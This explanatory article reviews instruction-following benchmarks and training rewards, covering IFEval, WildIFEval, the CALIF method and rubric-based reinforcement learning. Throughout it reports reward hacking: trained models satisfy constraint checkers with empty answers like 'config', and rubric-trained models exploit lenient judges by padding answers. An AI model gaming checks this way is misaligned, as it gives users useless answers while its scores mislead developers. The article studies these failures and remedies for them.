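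Yoon and colleagues report that Artificial Analysis, a widely used evaluation site, measures instruction following only by IFBench's constraint scores, and that several developers do the same in their technical reports.

High scores can also depend on a prompt's wording. Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built an extended version of IFEval in *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*. Zhou and Shbita cite their finding that scores can drop by up to 61.8% when someone rephrases or reorders the constraints. Zhou and Shbita also point out that some developers train on data structured like IFEval's prompts, which could explain part of such a drop.

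### Why the rankings still agree

Although IFEval missed so much, it seems to rank models well. Lior and colleagues compared its ranking with WildIFEval's and found a Kendall correlation of 0.90. If there were no ties, the two benchmarks put 95% of the pairs of models in the same order. Rankings based on different classes of constraint also largely agree. A developer who only wanted to know which of these models best followed real users' instructions could have run IFEval and saved a lot of money on judging.

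This is good evidence that models that are better at satisfying checkable constraints tend to be better at satisfying others too. But WildIFEval's ranking of models correlates even more strongly with the rankings from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in subjects such as law and medicine (0.96), and GPQA, a set of difficult science questions (0.93). Neither exam tests whether a model can write a calm letter. The correlation therefore mostly shows that some models are better than others at nearly everything, which almost any reasonable test would show.

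The models also ranged from fewer than 9 billion parameters to more than 70 billion, so many of the comparisons were easy.

A ranking also can't show that all the scores are too high. Suppose three models pass 60%, 75% and 90% of a checker's tests, but satisfy the constraint while answering the request properly in only 40%, 55% and 70% of cases. The checker ranks the models in the right order, but every score is 20 points too high.

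Now suppose the developer of the second model trains it on the same kind of checker. It then passes 95% of the tests, but its share of proper answers falls to 45%. It now ranks first on the checker, although the third model is much better. As with the search for "sorry", training can remove the relationship that made the measure useful.

That may be how both findings can be right. WildIFEval's models all date from early 2025 or before. Yoon and colleagues tested models from 2026 and observed that models whose developers used reinforcement learning for instruction following tend to score high on constraints but get low ratings for quality.

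Another weakness of the 0.90 correlation is that WildIFEval's scores come from a model judge. In the first version of the paper, human annotators agreed with the judge on only 15 of 20 responses. Random errors by the judge would probably make the two rankings look less alike than they are, but a judge that was too generous to fluent models could make them look more alike.

Even an accurate ranking doesn't show a developer what to fix. Zhou and Shbita say that current evaluations of such tasks "can rank models" but do little to help people understand or improve them. A landlord choosing between two models may need only the ranking, but a developer also needs to know whether a model failed because it misread the request or because it can't count words.

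### What the reward leaves out

When developers train a model on checkers, the usual reward for a response is the share of constraints it satisfies. Yoon and colleagues use Bayes' rule, a basic formula of probability, to work out what this reward omits. If x is the request, c the constraints and y a response, then

p(y | x, c) = p(c | y, x) × p(y | x) / p(c | x)

The left side is the probability of the response given both the request and the constraints. The denominator on the right is the same for every response, so the most probable response is the one with the highest value of

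log p(c | y, x) + log p(y | x)

The first term is high if the response satisfies the constraints, and a checker can replace it. The second is high if the response is a likely answer to the request without the constraints, but the reward includes only the first term.

Suppose the landlord's only constraint is the 150-word limit, and the model writes either a 140-word letter or the single word "Water." Both satisfy the limit, so the first term is zero for both (the logarithm of 1). But "Water." is a very unlikely answer to a request for a letter to tenants, so its second term is far lower. The formula therefore scores the letter far higher, while the checker gives both the same reward.

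With several constraints, the checker may even score "Water." higher than a fuller answer. A one-word answer has no commas, doesn't repeat a word and can't contain an overlong sentence. A model that must satisfy many such constraints can avoid mistakes by writing less.

Yoon and colleagues used 95,373 prompts, each with one to five checkable constraints, to see what training does in practice. They trained two small Qwen3 models, each with and without reasoning, and the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3. The table shows averages across these five setups, including results for CALIF, the researchers' own method, which adds a second component to the reward.

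| | Before training | Trained on checkers | Trained with CALIF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constraint score on IFBench (0–100) | 26.98 | 44.93 | 34.64 |
| Answer quality (1–10) | 4.51 | 2.96 | 4.59 |
| Change in quality where the response already passed before training | – | −1.26 | +0.01 |
| Change in quality where it passed only after training | – | −2.05 | −0.28 |
| Rubric-based scores better than before training | – | 14 of 45 | 40 of 45 |

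Training on checkers greatly improved the constraint scores but made the answers much worse. In the third row, quality fell by 1.26 points even on prompts where the model had already satisfied the constraints. The limits that constraints place on what a model can write don't explain that drop, so much of the loss was unnecessary.

In one of those prompts, the user asked the model to explain a piece of Python code without using any word more than five times. Before training, the model gave a short, clear explanation that passed the check and got a rating of 7. After training on checkers, the model answered only "config", which also passed but got a 1. In another prompt, the user asked for definitions of four musical terms, with "!?!?" in place of bullet points. The trained model listed the terms with the right markers but didn't define them.

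The last row shows whether the training helped with other kinds of instruction. Yoon and colleagues tested the models on AdvancedIF, ComplexBench and FollowBench, a benchmark that adds constraints to a request one at a time. These benchmarks give nine scores for each of the five setups, and the models trained on checkers improved on only 14 of the 45.

ComplexBench has separate scores for format, word use, meaning and usefulness. Training on checkers improved the format score, which is roughly what the programs rewarded, in four of the five setups, but lowered the other three scores in every setup. The 4-billion-parameter model with reasoning did better, improving on six of its nine scores. Training on checkers may therefore do less harm to larger reasoning models, but the study included no model with more than 8 billion parameters.

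The pattern also appears in OLMo 3, a family of models whose developers released versions from before and after this stage of training. In all three pairs, the later version satisfied more constraints but answered the requests less well. The training also included other tasks, so the checkers may not have caused the whole difference.

### Rewarding a natural answer

An obvious remedy is to add the missing term to the reward. Yoon and colleagues measure it with a copy of the model from before training. They show this copy the request without the constraints and calculate how probable it finds each *token* (a word or part of a word) of the response:

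ℓ(y; x) = (1/T) × Σ log p(yₜ | x, earlier tokens)

T is the number of tokens in the response. A value of −1.5 means the tokens had a typical probability of about 22%, and −5.9 means about 0.3%. The smallest model averaged roughly −1.5 before training on checkers and −5.9 after.

Simply rewarding high values doesn't work, because repetitive text is very predictable. When the researchers tried it on the smallest model, its average response grew from 485 tokens to 1,677, much of it repetition, and its quality rating fell from 3.98 to 1.91.

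CALIF, short for Calibrated Likelihood for Instruction Following, rewards values within a range instead. Before training begins, the model answers each prompt twice, once with the constraints and once without. The value of ℓ for the first answer is the lower limit, ℓ₀, and the value for the second is the upper limit, ℓ₁. During training, the reward for a response with checker score r is

- r, if ℓ is below ℓ₀
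- r + 0.1, if ℓ is between ℓ₀ and ℓ₁ and r is above zero
- 0, if ℓ is above ℓ₁

Suppose the landlord's request has two checkable constraints, ℓ₀ is −1.5 and ℓ₁ is −1.0. In this invented case, four responses would get these rewards:

| Response | Constraints satisfied | ℓ | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Water." | 2 of 2 | −5.0 | 1.0 |
| A proper letter | 2 of 2 | −1.2 | 1.1 |
| A proper letter with one constraint broken | 1 of 2 | −1.2 | 0.6 |
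| One sentence repeated 20 times | 2 of 2 | −0.4 | 0 |

The bonus is small, but training compares responses to the same prompt. If they all satisfy the constraints, only the bonus makes the reward for "Water." differ from the reward for the proper letter. However, "Water." still earns more than a letter with one broken constraint, so CALIF weakens the incentive to give empty answers but doesn't remove it.

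In the experiments, CALIF kept answer quality at about its original level and raised the average constraint score by 7.7 points. Training on checkers alone raised the score by 18 points, but some of that gain came from answers that nobody would want. CALIF did better than training on checkers alone on 41 of the 45 rubric-based scores, and the four exceptions were all format scores.

Both limits are necessary. Without the lower one, the smallest model's quality rating fell to 2.16, the same as with checkers alone, and without the upper one it fell to 3.51. The researchers also tried strengthening the usual penalty for moving too far from the original model. But with a penalty strong enough to preserve answer quality, the constraint score rose only from 22.2 to 23.0.

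The remedy depends on the original model already giving good answers to requests without constraints, because those answers set the standard. The average rating of 4.59 out of 10 is also still low. CALIF doesn't check the constraints that code cannot check. A cold letter and a warm one could both be likely answers to the landlord's request, and they would earn the same bonus.

### Rubrics as rewards

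Developers can also reward a model for satisfying those other constraints by having a judge model apply a rubric to each response. He and colleagues, who created AdvancedIF, trained Meta's Llama 4 Maverick this way. Experts can't write rubrics for a huge set of training prompts, so the researchers trained a model to write them. A judge they had trained on experts' verdicts scored the responses, and they added criteria to stop Maverick from exploiting the rubrics. The training raised Maverick's AdvancedIF score by 6.7 percentage points.

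This is a substantial gain on instructions that include tone and style, and code could not have provided the reward for many of them. But AdvancedIF, like the training, scores responses with rubrics and a model judge. If the training made responses worse in ways that rubrics don't cover, the benchmark would be unlikely to show it.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) looked for such problems in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to answer medical and scientific questions, and a model judge applied a rubric to each answer. In some runs the judge was GPT-4o-mini, which is inexpensive but makes more mistakes, and in others it was GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) checked the answers but did not influence the training.

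The researchers took the criteria that the training judge had newly accepted since the previous check, 25 training steps earlier. They calculated the share that all three panel members rejected, giving more weight to more important criteria.

| Training judge | Agreement with the panel before training | New passes rejected in medicine | New passes rejected in science |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 83% in medicine, 76% in science | 39%, rising to 65% | 63%, rising to 75% |
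| GPT-OSS-120B | 92% in both | 15–21% | 19–28% |

Before training, GPT-4o-mini wrongly accepted about 10% of all medical criteria. By the end of training, about two-thirds of the new passes were wrong, because training also rewards answers that the judge wrongly accepts. The panel members can also be wrong, but these figures count only unanimous rejections, so they are more likely to be too low than too high.

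With the better judge, the error rate didn't rise over time. HealthBench, a separate medical test, showed the same difference. The model trained with GPT-4o-mini as the judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450, while the model trained with GPT-OSS-120B was still improving at the end.

Mahmoud and colleagues classified 53,447 cases in which a judge wrongly accepted a criterion as met. In 36%, the answer met only part of the criterion. For example, if the landlord's rubric required an apology and an offer of help, the judge might accept a letter with only the apology. In another 35%, the judge gave credit for something that the answer only implied or left unsupported. In the other 29%, the judge accepted something on roughly the right subject, such as advice to use less water when the criterion required advice to store some. The proportions were almost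 the same for both judges, although GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many mistakes.

Because a developer can't always afford three leading models to check on the judge, the researchers propose a warning sign that needs no judge. They put the rubric in the model's prompt, have the model write answers, and measure how much less probable those answers become when the rubric is removed. The gap should shrink as the model learns to do what the rubric asks without seeing it. In all four main runs, the narrowing of the gap closely tracked the panel's scores (correlations of 0.91 to 0.97). With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the gap stopped shrinking partway through, while the training reward kept rising to the end.

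Better judging didn't solve the whole problem. Even in the runs with the stronger judge, models that judged answers without a rubric preferred those from before the training. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, less concise and less relevant. The rubrics mostly rewarded answers for including particular content, and no criterion had a negative weight, so a model could raise its score by adding statements.

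The judges in that comparison were also language models, and doctors and scientists might not agree with them. But the result is plausible, because a rambling two-page letter could satisfy all three of the landlord's questions about an apology.

Rubrics and checkers therefore fail in somewhat different ways. A word counter can count the words in every response correctly and still reward "Water." A rubric can cover much more of what the user wanted, but the judge can misread a response, and whoever writes the rubric can forget to include that letters should be short.

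### What code does better

The most obvious advantage of code, for the constraints it can check, is cost. Yoon and colleagues had to score about three million responses per model over four passes through their training data, with eight responses to each prompt. A word counter can do this for almost nothing. At a tenth of a cent per response, a model judge would cost about $3,000, or about $30,000 if it judged ten criteria separately.

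A checker also can't favour a response for resembling its own writing, as a model judge might. Zhou and Shbita compared six benchmarks of complex instruction following and classed only IFEval as objective and reproducible. Two laboratories that run the same checker on the same responses will get the same score, even years apart. A company may have withdrawn its commercial judge by then.

When a coded checker makes a mistake, a programmer can usually find the cause and fix it, whereas GPT-4o-mini's tendency to accept half-met criteria can't be corrected by changing a line of code. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* audited its checkers and found 5,733 discrepancies, equal to 10.2% of the recorded failures. In one kind of case, a model wrote five sentences and a block of computer code, but the checker counted eight sentences because it also split the text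 at the full stops inside the code. Removing the code before counting fixed the error. Ten of the 30 types of constraint had no discrepancies.

Code does especially well when it can inspect the result of a task directly. *OpenComputer* (2026) tested AI agents that operate ordinary computer programs. On 120 tasks, checkers coded for these tasks agreed with human verdicts on the agents' success 113 times, and a model judge agreed 95 times. The judge worked from screenshots, where a nearly correct result can look finished. The checkers read the exact state of the application, including details that never appeared on the screen.

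Developers can check hard constraints with code and soft ones with a model judge, which Peng and colleagues found worked much better than using either method for both. WildIFEval might also benefit from this combination, because it uses a model judge for every constraint. All the models did markedly worse on length than on other constraints. Lior and colleagues acknowledge that the judge may be part of the reason, and counting words with code could show whether it is.
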